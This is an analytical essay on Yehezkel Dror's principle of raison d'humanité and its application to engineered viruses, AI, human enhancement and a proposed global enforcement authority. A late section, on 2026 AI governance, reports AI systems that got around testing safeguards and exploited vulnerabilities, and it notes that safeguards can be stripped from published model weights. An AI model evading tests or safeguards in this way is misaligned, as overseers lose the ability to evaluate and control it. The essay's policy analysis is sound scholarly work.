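# Yehezkel Dror's raison d'humanité and the governing of technologies that endanger humanity

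## From reason of state to reason of humanity

Raison d'humanité, or reason of humanity, is the principle that the survival and future of the human species override the interests of any state. The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror (1928–2026) proposed it in the 1990s and spent the last decades of his life working out what it would require of governments. He modelled the name on raison d'état, or reason of state, the older doctrine that preserving the state can justify a ruler setting aside ordinary law or morality. Dror kept the structure of that doctrine but replaced the state with humanity. He thought that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and the means to alter human biology endangered the whole species, and that states pursuing their own interests would not contain the danger.

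### Raison d'état

Giovanni Botero, a former Jesuit from Piedmont, wrote the first book-length treatment of reason of state, *Della ragion di stato* (1589). He defined a state as firm rule over a people, and reason of state as knowledge of the means to found, preserve and extend such rule. Botero disliked courtiers invoking Machiavelli to excuse what conscience forbids, and he wanted a prudence that a Christian prince could practise. But the term kept its harsher sense, in which a ruler may break a treaty, deceive an ally or imprison a subject without trial if the safety of the state depends on it. He may not do these things to enrich himself or settle a grudge, because only the state's interest justifies them.

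The German historian Friedrich Meinecke wrote the classic history of reason of state in 1924, after the First World War. He held that every state has, at any moment, a best course of action for staying healthy and strong, and that the statesman's task is to recognise and follow it. The justification is necessity. Without a secure state, nobody enforces the law or protects the ordinary life in which people can be moral, so the state's guardian may have to break the rules to save the state that makes them possible. This troubled Meinecke, who thought that power tempts whoever holds it and that a statesman who does wrong for the state's sake is still guilty.

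### Dror and his diagnosis

Dror came to his principle after long service to the Israeli state. Born in Vienna, he moved to Palestine in 1938 and joined the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1957. From 1968 to 1970 he worked at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that helped plan Cold War strategy, where he developed the idea of the "crazy state", one that pursues fanatical goals without the usual weighing of gains and losses. He advised Israeli prime ministers and sat on the commission that investigated Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. He died on 1 January 2026, aged 97.

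The principle first appears in a report that Dror wrote for the Club of Rome, an international association concerned with humanity's long-term problems. Messner (2010), in *Is the earth still governable?*, dates the report to 1994 and summarizes its thesis that nation-states can secure their prosperity only if humankind learns to govern the earth as a whole. The English edition, *The Capacity to Govern* (2001), was the first report on governance that the Club commissioned and approved. Dror developed the idea most fully in the 350-page *Avant-Garde Politician* (2014), and restated parts of it in short essays for the World Academy of Art and Science, an international fellowship of scholars. He then published *For Rulers* (2017), a 116-page manual for the leaders he called Homo Sapiens Governors, and *Steering Human Evolution* (2020), which sets out eighteen theses on the species' future.

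All of them rest on one diagnosis, which starts from the first nuclear bombs. In a 2020 chapter reprinted by the Policy Studies Organization (2024), Dror wrote that before the bombs, even rulers who caused enormous wars did not change the long-term history of humanity. The European conquest of the Americas looks like a counterexample, but his argument requires only the weaker claim that no earlier ruler could have ended the species. Dror even thought that some wars had done good in the long run, by pushing people towards cooperation and new technology, but he saw no such benefit in nuclear weapons or synthetic viruses.

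Humanity can now remake or destroy itself. Dror proposed two names for the resulting epoch, "Anthropo-transmutation" in *Priming Political Leaders for Fateful Choices* and "Anthroporegenesis" in *Saving Humanity from Itself* (2017). He found "Anthropocene" too narrow because it refers to the human effect on the Earth's ecosystems and leaves out the power to change what human beings are.

Dror believed that values and institutions had not kept up. He wrote that leaders and their publics both put raison d'état first, and that a politician who diverts resources to the future of humanity risks losing the next election. He also did not expect human nature to improve in time. *Preventing Hell on Earth* (2015) lists seven dangerous tendencies, among them tribalism, greed and a readiness to regard killing as a moral duty, and observes that neither education nor totalitarian attempts to produce a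 "new human being" got rid of them. Much of this rests on examples and on his own years among politicians. His point about elections is the firmest because anyone can check the incentive it describes, which is that politicians gain no votes from people not yet born.

### The three imperatives

What should take the place of raison d'état? Michael Marien, in *Humanity-Craft for New Epoch Leaders*, a review of the 2014 book, reports Dror's answer as three imperatives:

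1. Survival. Governments must assure the long-term survival of the species and prevent serious harm to large numbers of people.
2. Inhibition of species change. The world must rigorously control the making, spread and use of knowledge and technologies for human enhancement that would change the species. Human enhancement here means altering the body, for example by drugs or genetic engineering, to raise abilities or lengthen life.
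3. Flourishing. Within the limits that the first two set, governments should work hard for the long-term flourishing of humanity in many forms, while also meeting people's present needs. Societies may choose their own ways of flourishing if they leave others the same choice and respect universal human rights.

The first two make up raison d'humanité proper, and Dror gives them absolute priority whenever something important for humanity's future is at stake. Flourishing is a goal to pursue within the limits they set. A government choosing among research programmes would first rule out any that endangered the species or threatened to change it without control, then ask which of the rest would do people the most good.

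The ranking of the first two imperatives is less clear, because enhancement might serve survival. In *Unfit for the Future*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that ordinary human morality falls short of what survival now requires, and they recommend improving it with technology. Dror put their book on the reading list for a seminar he proposed for political leaders. He wanted participants to discuss its proposal as a tragic choice, in which every option sacrifices something important, and he held that no algorithm could settle such questions.

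Raison d'humanité's debt to raison d'état is clearest when it is compared with Dror's 2008 essay in The Forward, *When Survival of the Jewish People Is at Stake*. He argued there that the duty to keep the Jewish people in existence outweighs nearly all other values. He gave four grounds: any people's inherent right to exist, two thousand years of persecution, the ethical contributions that Jews could still make if their existence were stable, and Israel's position as the only democracy whose existence is endangered by hostile forces. He added that leaders should violate other values as little as possible and with regret, and that nothing could justify initiating genocide.

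The argument has the same structure if "humanity" replaces "the Jewish people". A supreme interest still permits painful breaches of other norms. But two of the four grounds no longer apply, because humanity has no history of persecution by outsiders and no hostile neighbours. The danger comes from its own members, which changes the moral position more than Dror acknowledged. A state that sets morality aside to survive often harms foreigners. Under raison d'humanité there are no foreigners, so every burden imposed in humanity's name falls on some of its own members.

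Under raison d'humanité, the state's interests can be sacrificed for humanity's. Marien reports that Dror wanted states to give up part of their sovereignty and researchers to give up part of their freedom. National leaders would have to practise what Dror called humanity-craft, statecraft on behalf of the whole species. He hoped their own countries would usually gain from this in the long run, but he conceded in the 2020 chapter that some would not, and that a leader might then have to give global needs partial priority, perhaps secretly, over those of their own country. Marien thinks governments sometimes act on the principle without naming it, and he gives the international response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as an example.

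Human rights also reach across borders, but they protect each person, often against a majority or a government that claims to act for the common good. Dror's principle protects humanity as a whole, including people not yet born, and it can weigh against the interests of individuals now alive. Dror wanted to add duties to human rights, and elsewhere he accepted limits on privacy and on access to dangerous knowledge. His explicit demand that societies respect universal rights belongs to the third imperative, which gives way when the imperatives conflict. On a strict reading, then, rights limit how people may flourish but not what governments may do for survival.

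A different rival puts the Earth first. *The capacity to govern*, a commentary on the 1994 report published by the Union of International Associations (UIA), which catalogues the world's international organisations, asks about a "raison de planète" of the kind that deep ecologists defend, and when it should take precedence over raison d'humanité. Dror's list of guiding values begins with humanity as the measure and includes protection of the planet's essential physical conditions, which suggests that he would protect a forest or a climate because people depend on it. A deep ecologist, who thinks that other living things matter for their own sake, would protect them even where people could do without them. The two views lead to the same measures in most environmental policy, but they conflict completely over the sect that Dror imagines in 2015, whose members want to eliminate humanity so that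 "Mother Earth" can take over.

### A "crazy" state with nuclear bombs

Dror gave his readers practice dilemmas. Marien lists seven, including a "crazy" country with nuclear bombs. The analysis below is a reconstruction from Dror's other writings and not his own solution. Suppose that a fanatical government, C, has a few nuclear bombs and has sworn to destroy its neighbour, A. A distant power, B, buys C's oil and is out of range of its bombs.

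Reason of state justifies harsh measures by A's leader, and Dror spelled out many of them for Israel. In *Israel Is Among the Few States in the World Facing Existential Danger* he called for keeping such weapons out of hostile hands and for total deterrence, including a plain message that anyone who threatens Israel's existence will face annihilation. In the 2008 essay he argued that Israel could justifiably use weapons of mass destruction if its survival probably required it, even if many innocent people would die. But deterrence works poorly against C if C is "crazy" in Dror's sense and ignores losses, so A has a strong motive to strike early. Under the same doctrine, B's leader keeps buying the oil and stays out of the quarrel. Neither leader has misapplied the doctrine, but each has ignored deaths in the other's country except where they affect his own.

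Reason of humanity takes away both B's excuse and A's freedom to act at will. Both leaders now have to ask which course leaves the least danger to the species and the least serious harm to large numbers of people. Dror's 2015 essay suggests a joint demand that C disarm, then due warning, then measured force under a world body he calls the Global Authority. A and B would also have to hand over their bombs, because Dror wanted only global authorities to possess mass-killing weapons.

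In a harder version of this case, the two doctrines lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose A's only effective strike carries a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that ends the species, but if A waits, there is a 50 per cent chance that C destroys A and nobody else. Reason of state favours the strike. If the species has absolute priority, A must not strike, and its leader has to accept even odds of national destruction for everyone else's sake. It is hard to imagine the Dror of 2008 giving an Israeli prime minister that advice.

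The answer also depends on how much harm the bombs could do. A handful could kill millions of people without making extinction more likely. The case would then fall under the survival imperative only through its second half, which covers serious harm to many people, and A's own citizens would be among them. That might make the answer favour a strike again.

### Does survival deserve absolute priority?

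Dror asserts the priority more often than he argues for it. A reconstruction of the case from his writings needs four premises:

1. Human beings can now bring about their own extinction.
2. Extinction is irreversible, and every other human good, including states and rights, depends on there being people.
3. When a condition of all other goods conflicts with one of those goods, the condition comes first, whatever the amounts at stake.
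4. States that pursue their own interests will not reliably protect the species.

These premises imply that human survival should override the interests of states, and that someone other than states acting separately must ensure it.

The first premise is plausible as a claim about what is merely possible. The second is close to undeniable, and Dror relied on the same idea in 2008, when he said that the Jewish people needed a stable existence to contribute anything further. The fourth is also well supported, as B's conduct in the nuclear case illustrates, but it concerns who should protect the species, not how much weight survival deserves.

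The third premise turns a very important interest into an absolute one, and it is the weakest of the four. People need to stay alive to have anything else in their lives, yet sensible people still drive across town to see a friend. They accept a small risk of death for the sake of the goods that life makes possible. Dror needs to explain why a species should never do the same, and he does not.

Dror's essays mostly take for granted that the species should be the main perspective. A defender could appeal to the second premise, since people have to exist to enjoy whatever else one values, but Dror does not make this reply himself. He comes closest to a defence in the 2020 chapter, where he argues that election by today's voters does not by itself entitle leaders to shape the lives of generations who had no say. That is a reason to care about future people, which is different from caring about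 *Homo sapiens*. Someone who cared only about how future people fare might welcome a successor species that lived better than we do, but Dror's second imperative would hold that successor back. His best reason for doing so is caution about unforeseeable consequences. Caution could justify a long delay, but the case for it would weaken as knowledge grew, so it cannot support a permanent preference for the present form of the species.

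The UIA commentary grants that Dror makes a strong case for categorical imperatives, rules that bind whatever the circumstances, but warns that skilled people can use such rules to disguise abuse, as they have done with "peace". The history of raison d'état supports this worry, since rulers have often passed off their own interest as the state's. Raison d'humanité could disguise greater abuses, because whoever can get an issue classified as a threat to the species gains the right to override nearly everything else. Dror saw some of the danger and wanted strict oversight and a narrow mandate for any world body. The UIA commentary proposes devil's advocates, who would try to break each imperative as experts try to break security systems to test them. The two remedies are compatible, and both rest on the view that the principle alone cannot prevent its misuse.

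If survival has strict priority, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by even a tiny amount beats every policy that does not, however much good the others would do. Suppose that closing all the world's biology laboratories lowered the chance by one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, the expected saving would be 0.008 of a life (8 billion divided by 1 trillion), and the world would lose all future medicine that depends on those laboratories. Strict priority would still require the closure. The third imperative would also almost never affect a decision, since nearly every large decision shifts the chance of extinction slightly, and flourishing would count only when policies were exactly tied on survival.

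Ordinary weighing does not entirely avoid the problem. If one counts ten quadrillion possible future lives, the same one-in-a-trillion reduction is worth ten thousand lives in expectation, and tiny probabilities begin to dominate again. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and it is a problem for anyone who multiplies small chances by enormous stakes.

Dror would have rejected this arithmetic. In the 2020 chapter he calls high-stakes choices "fuzzy gambles", in which leaders don't know the possible outcomes well enough to assign probabilities. He argues that neither rational choice theory nor Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in, can handle such choices. His discussion of the murderous sect is also milder than his slogan. He supposes that one of its members is an outstanding bioengineer who makes a virus able to kill most of humanity, calls the probability low,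 and concludes that a paradigm for human welfare must not ignore such possibilities. That conclusion doesn't require the risk to override every other concern. He also wanted to maintain general support for science, which would be hard to justify on a strict reading of the survival imperative.

A more defensible version, again a reconstruction, would give survival priority only above some threshold, when a danger has a credible mechanism and a probability high enough to worry about. The threshold would have to apply to dangers together, because a hundred independent risks of one in a thousand each seem negligible individually, but the chance that at least one occurs is 9.5 per cent. Since Dror distrusted numerical probabilities, somebody would have to set the threshold by judgment, and the UIA writer expects the abuse to occur at that step.

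## Applying the principle to AI, engineered viruses and human enhancement

Dror's proposals varied by technology. In *Priming Political Leaders for Fateful Choices*, he asked whether people can label a technology good or bad in advance. A virus made for mass killing is bad and a genetic immunization against most cancers is good, and neither judgement requires new values. Human enhancement is harder to judge, because nobody can foresee what it would do to human societies. In his 2015 essay, Dror wrote that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of genes and organisms, could bring either enormous benefit or great danger. He wanted strict limits on work that could produce mass-killing viruses and leaned towards prohibiting enhancement that might alter the species, but he had no comparable rule for AI.

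### Engineered viruses

Dror feared that making a deadly virus would soon require very little equipment. He imagined fanatics mutating viruses in "kitchen laboratories", and a year later he added that a virus might escape by accident. He proposed limiting both research that people could use for mass killing and the spread of its findings and tools.

Research that could lead to a mass-killing virus may be harder to judge than the virus itself. In the 2020 chapter that the Policy Studies Organization reprinted, Dror proposed an anonymous essay test for members of parliament and ministers. One question is what to do about a technology that will probably prevent cancer but will also let people prepare mass-killing viruses in kitchen laboratories. In 2014 he had used the cancer treatment and the virus as clear examples of good and bad, but in this question a single technology produces both. He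 offered to bet 100 to 1 that very few politicians would pass the test, but he gave no model answer.

Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If a released virus would kill four billion, the technology would be expected to save more lives than it takes as long as the yearly chance of a release stays below 1 in 400. If the virus might end the species, giving survival absolute priority would rule the technology out at a far lower chance of release. A government could also take a middle course between full release and a ban, by having a few secure laboratories make the treatment for everyone and keep the method to themselves. Dror's limit on the spread of tools allows this arrangement, though it works only while the method stays secret.

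Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI brings kitchen laboratories closer to reality. They randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

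This is evidence that beginners lacked practical skill and that a chatbot's advice did not replace it. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Dror's worst case was an outstanding bioengineer who joins a murderous sect, and a trial with novices cannot show how much AI would help someone like that.

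### What Dror wrote about AI

Dror's most detailed remarks on AI concern work. He called its effect on labour markets a "relatively simple example" of disruption, in which high productivity with far fewer workers would make current ideas of employment obsolete. He thought this benign compared with the full potential of AI, robotics and synthetic biology. By 2015 he described a more serious prospect, in which AI-equipped robots, together with molecular engineering, would leave most of humanity without work for the first time in history. A guaranteed income might deal with the economic side, but he worried that people with more leisure to think about the certainty of death might look for beliefs that give life meaning, and that some of those beliefs might be fanatical.

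Marien reports that the desirable scenarios in the 2014 book include a release from wearisome work that lets culture thrive. Much of the uncertainty about this prospect is factual, because nobody knows what billions of people would do with the free time. Studies of people who live without work could reduce that uncertainty. They could not settle whether a life of harmless virtual entertainment is a good one, and on that question the values for judging AI are, as Dror held, "missing or at best underdeveloped".

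Dror was much more certain about weapons. He expected autonomous killer robots to become widely available, some of them as drones that could reach anywhere, and he compared their effects to those of engineered viruses. The robots would allow both targeted assassination and impersonal mass slaughter. His proposal to let only global authorities possess mass-killing weapons would presumably cover them.

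Dror was much less definite about AI in general. He described its potential dangers, which he did not name, as "hotly debated" and thought it "far from clear" what anyone could do about them, especially since the benefits could be enormous. He concluded that petitions and referendums could not sensibly decide such questions, which strain even outstanding philosophers and scientists. He also complained that the decisions would fall to politicians who did not understand the questions either.

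Dror had moved robotics up his list by 2020. In his chapter in the Policy Studies Organization volume, he placed it with nuclear weapons and climate change among the challenges already fateful for humanity, and he put radical human enhancement further off. He cited *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines far more capable than people. But his own test question for politicians was about the social implications of "quasi-intelligent robots", a phrase he had already used in 2014. None of these passages describes an AI system escaping human control.

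Dror's *Steering Human Evolution* also touches on more advanced machines. Its index lists artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and an "AI Nanny" on the same page, and autonomous weapons on a later one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel coined "AI Nanny" for a mildly superhuman system that would watch over the world and delay more dangerous technologies until people understood them better. The publisher's list gives Dror's third thesis as "humanity probably fails supermind test". The index does not show whether he welcomed such a system, and the thesis title does not include his argument, so the essays are a better guide to his views.

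### A cautious ban on enhancement

Dror found human enhancement the most perplexing subject. His examples in the 2014 essay include raising average life expectancy to 120 good years and raising some forms of intelligence by half. Both seem beneficial, but he considered their social effects unpredictable. He also saw no forum able and entitled to set the norms. Those norms would be harder to enforce than norms for plainly dangerous technologies, because much of the research serves both good and bad ends.

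Dror said he tended to support a very cautious norm prohibiting all enhancement research and technology that may affect the future of the species, "broadly defined". He also wanted exploratory work to help people learn quickly and build more general norms. A "Super-Helsinki" committee structure would oversee this. The name recalls the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's 1964 principles for research on human beings. Israelis call the hospital boards that review such research Helsinki committees.

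Dror asked for somewhat less in 2015. As a minimum first step, he wanted strict global regulation of all enhancement research and a ban on work on explosive subjects such as human cloning. The ban would last until the world agreed on an ethical code, which it would revise from time to time. He feared super-warriors, and super-humans whose existence would destroy any idea of human equality. He also raised the possibility of *Homo superior*, a new species that might eliminate the present one. Yet he granted that drugs or genetic engineering might, at very high risk, reduce the dangerous tendencies that education had failed to remove.

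The two halves of the 2014 proposal conflict. If the ban covers any research that may affect the species, it leaves little for the exploratory programme to study. Animal experiments do not solve this problem, since Dror thought raising the intelligence of chimpanzees would also have inconceivable results. The proposal works better if the ban covers only changes that people would inherit or could not undo, and the committees may approve small trials of everything else. A mistake in such a trial would harm its volunteers, but the harm would not pass to their descendants.

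### Half a million dollars for forty more years

Marien lists a dilemma from the 2014 book that tests the enhancement rule. A political leader must decide what to do about a new technology that lets people live to 120 in good health, at a cost of $500,000 per person. Dror thought such questions so hard that, in the 2020 chapter, he expected trouble finding anyone qualified to teach moral judgement about scarce life-prolonging resources. This report reconstructs an answer from his three imperatives (survival, inhibition of species change, and flourishing).

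Treating all eight billion people would cost $4 quadrillion, more than thirty times the world's annual economic output. But for one person who would otherwise die at 80, the treatment would cost $12,500 per extra year of life, less than health services in rich countries often pay for a year of good health. Rich countries would therefore have good reason to buy it, while most of the world could not afford it.

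The survival imperative gives no clear reason to forbid life-extending treatment. Longer lives do not threaten the species directly, but they might do so indirectly, for instance if the treatment kept a reckless dictator in power for another forty years, or if people who could not afford it went to war with those who could. These dangers are too speculative to justify a ban unless every tiny risk to survival counts, and they would be better reasons for term limits and a lower price.

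The second imperative matters more, and it requires rigorous control only of enhancement that changes the species. Longer life is one of Dror's own examples of enhancement, but the control would apply to edits to inherited genes and not to a life-extending pill whose effects end with the patient. The tentative ban of 2014 is broader, because it covers anything that may affect the species' future. If most people lived to 120, families, careers and politics would be different, so on that reading the ban forbids even the pill outside the exploratory programme.

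The treatment would serve human flourishing, since forty healthy years are a great good. But the third imperative also requires governments to meet people's present needs. If $5,000 spent on basic medicine can save a child, one treatment costs as much as saving a hundred children, so a government that can't afford both should pay for the medicine first. The third imperative would also allow societies to choose differently, as long as they didn't take that choice away from others.

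Together the imperatives suggest supervised trials of the non-inherited version, public research to bring down the price, and no general sale until the trials have shown what happens. Many people now alive would die waiting, and Dror's ranking gives their deaths less weight than a change in the species that nobody has shown to be harmful. Sanitation, vaccines and medicine have already raised average life expectancy from about 30 years in 1800 to more than 70 today, and they changed families and politics at least as much as another forty years of life would. Yet a rule as broad as the one of 2014 might have stopped vaccination. Dror could reply that these advances let more people reach an age that some had always reached, whereas healthy life to 120 for everyone has no precedent. That difference is real, but it supports trials more than prohibition.

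### Machines that outperform people

Suppose the new technology is instead an AI system that does nearly all mental work better than people, including the work of doctors, judges and ministers. The survival imperative is easy to apply here because it covers any cause of extinction or serious mass harm. If the system might escape control or help someone build a virus, governments have to deal with that danger before they consider the benefits.

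Suppose the system is safe in this sense, and governments gradually hand their decisions over to it because its decisions turn out better. Nobody dies, but people stop governing themselves. In Marien's wording, the second imperative concerns technologies "for human enhancement". Read literally, it would cover a brain implant or an AI-designed gene edit, but not an AI system that makes a government's decisions, because that system changes nobody's body. The handover would then be a question of flourishing, which each society could settle for itself.

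The principle can arguably be read more broadly. Dror calls the new epoch "Anthropo-transmutation", a term that covers changes in human nature and in basic features of human existence, and a species that no longer makes its own decisions has surely changed in a basic feature. In the 2020 chapter he also insisted that choices between values depend on human judgement. And it would be odd to restrain a biological successor to *Homo sapiens* while allowing a mechanical one.

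But Dror's usage counts against this reading. In 2015 he named AI and human enhancement as separate fields, and his answer to machines that take over human work was to rethink employment, probably with a guaranteed income, rather than prohibit the machines. A broad reading would also be hard to limit, since writing and contraception changed basic features of human existence too. It is better to treat the extension to AI as an amendment that someone has to defend. They could argue that a society that has forgotten how to govern itself may be unable to reverse its decisions.

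### Ten to eighty years

Dror wanted leaders to plan over a horizon of ten to eighty years, divided into phases to suit each subject. He noted that people writing at the end of the nineteenth century had been completely wrong about the twentieth, and he thought that change was now faster and less regular. He considered eighty years long enough to include radical transformations and, because people live longer, short enough to avoid getting lost in speculation. In his view, only the duty to protect the species required looking further ahead. According to Marien, Dror's 2014 book uses horizons of five years, ten to twenty years for most thinking, and about a century for a few critical choices. In the 2020 chapter, Dror asks leaders to keep in mind a model of the next 50 to 100 years.

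Advanced AI may arrive before Dror's ten-to-eighty-year planning horizon begins. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. A leader who adopted Dror's horizon today would plan for 2036 onward.

This scenario could be wrong, but even a modest chance of so large a change within ten years makes ten years a poor starting point for a leader. The five-year horizon in Dror's own book would be better.

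Dror's longer time horizon suits human enhancement, where a treatment's effects may take a lifetime to appear and a committee can learn from one small trial before approving the next. For hard cases, he proposed developing the missing values, agreeing on them worldwide, and then enforcing them. But if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, governments will have to restrain some AI systems before agreeing on what those systems are for.

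## The case for a global authority with powers of enforcement

In *Priming Political Leaders for Fateful Choices*, Dror called for a world body with binding rules, surveillance and force to impose such restraint. He dismissed as "pipedreams" most proposals for "enlightened voluntarism", his term for the easiest arrangement, in which scientists, companies and states restrain themselves.

### Why Dror did not trust goodwill

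His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some technologies are so dangerous that a single defector can do catastrophic harm.
2. If limits are voluntary, some scientists, companies and states will break them.
3. The public will not press hard enough to bring the defectors into line.
4. So someone must enforce the limits everywhere, including on those who never agreed to them.

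The premise about a single defector rests mainly on engineered viruses. A tax system still works when a few people cheat, but a single violation might be enough to defeat a ban on making a virus that could kill most of humanity. Suppose a thousand laboratories could make such a virus, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping to a voluntary ban in a given year. The chance that at least one breaks the ban that year is 63 per cent.

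Dror expected each group to defect for its own reasons. A few scientists would break even an impressive code of ethics, some by choice and some under pressure from governments or companies. States would sign a covenant and secretly develop weapons to gain an advantage. Companies that kept dangerous tools off the market would leave all the profit to the few that sold them. Armed groups in failed states would never join any agreement, and he thought only force could contain the fanatical ones.

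History supports this premise well. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions because he feared Nazi Germany would use the results. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

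Dror thought the benefits of science were so visible that the public overlooked its dangers, which seemed hypothetical and far off. He expected no global mass movement to control dangerous knowledge, and noted that environmental movements had failed to secure adequate measures against greenhouse gases. But in 2015 he granted that popular pressure had helped to limit nuclear weapons and damage to the climate, "however inadequately". The case for a global authority therefore has to assume that popular pressure will be too weak, and how weak probably varies from one danger to another.

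Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth, that enforcement can stop nearly every defector. In the laboratory example, one laboratory breaks the ban in an average year, so inspectors who caught nine in ten would still miss one a decade on average. If a single miss means catastrophe, a fairly good world authority would only delay it. National laws and inspections might be enough if most misses would do limited harm.

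### A "circumscribed" Leviathan

Dror presented his design in the 2014 book as the work of a fictional think tank, Omega-Alpha, whose fifteen members propose a form of world government. Marien reports that they call it a "Circumscribed Global Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. A Humanity Constitution would define its powers, and it would have these parts:

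- a Global Authority of 16 members;
- a council of 16 eminent persons, which would check the Authority and also serve as a science court, a panel that rules on disputed scientific facts;
- a Global Constitutional Court;
- a surveillance system to detect potentially dangerous activities;
- a monopoly of all mass-killing weapons.

States would keep most ordinary government, such as schools, roads and policing. Dror thought humanity probably needed something close to this arrangement for "a couple of generations".

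Suppose the surveillance system finds a laboratory altering a deadly virus, and the host government insists that the work is vaccine research. On one plausible reading of the design, the science court would decide whether the work could produce a weapon, and the constitutional court would decide whether the Humanity Constitution lets the Authority intervene. The Authority could then order the laboratory to close and, after due warning, use force. Separating the two questions is sensible because a government could get a hearing on the science without disputing the Authority's right to exist. But the separation would achieve little if the same few powers appointed all three bodies.

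The mandate is also broader than "circumscribed" suggests. Dror's 2015 list of measures to enforce includes a global tax on capital, compulsory payments between countries, and two or three years of "humanity-service" for everyone aged 18 to 22. Some of these may be good policies, but a country that taxes capital lightly does not endanger the species. And if the Authority could conscript the world's young people, its powers would be hard to limit.

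Dror argued in 2015 that for at least eighty years only an Authority of the main powers, headed by China and the United States, might become feasible. He did not expect the world's people to elect it. He argued that it would probably take calamities to produce such a body, such as a war fought with mutated viruses, which might "clear the way" for a strict security regime. In *For Rulers*, he again predicted crises that would make unthinkable changes compelling.

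### AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments have so far relied heavily on promises to limit the dangers of AI, so AI is a good test of Dror's premises. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted another meeting there, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United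 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

The developers who signed promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked teeth. The signatories' commitment to verification is also uncertain, since verification is listed among the urgent needs in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch text, but not in the Canadian one.

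The Paris Call is relevant to the premise that some will defect but does not prove it, because Google could refuse to sign and still test its models more carefully than a company that signed. Dror also argued that no coalition of the willing can impose limits on the unwilling, and the absence of both leading AI powers supports him. A September accord at the White House is also relevant to the premise that some will defect. According to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026), large AI companies signed a "moral" agreement to control themselves. This is a pure form of enlightened voluntarism, and it will be tested when keeping the promise costs a signatory money.

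Politicians have pressed harder for controls than Dror expected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and possibly an international oversight body. Their text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Those incidents fell far short of a calamity, yet they prompted action from leaders who, on Dror's account, should have been too busy or too ignorant to care. This weakens the premise about public pressure only somewhat, because signing an appeal is much easier for a leader than holding back a national company.

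The premise about a single defector fits frontier AI less well than it fits viruses. Training such a model takes enormous data centres, so inspectors would have few sites to visit. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Doing so would not require watching everyone. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its safeguards, so the checks have to come before publication.

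Domestic law offers an alternative to both voluntary promises and a world authority. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Dror moves too quickly from the failure of voluntary limits to the need for a global enforcer. California can compel companies within its jurisdiction without a new world body, though its law doesn't reach a laboratory in China.

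### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom made the case more carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes". If people could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, any science student could have destroyed a city.

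Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably settle conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want destruction even if they would suffer greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

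He proposes extremely reliable policing inside every country to deal with a virus that anyone can make, with a global institution to compel states that refuse. For a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, he proposes global governance, and more surveillance of ordinary citizens might do nothing to help. Dror's Authority would have both functions, but an argument for one doesn't necessarily justify the other. An AI arms race between governments is mostly the second kind of danger, so it does little to justify watching people in their homes.

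Bostrom also describes a form the policing might take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Dror wanted surveillance to detect threats to humanity while "otherwise preserving privacy", but if people can make the virus in a kitchen, detecting it requires surveillance inside homes. Bostrom mentions milder measures that would deal with part of the danger, such as background checks in some laboratories and restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

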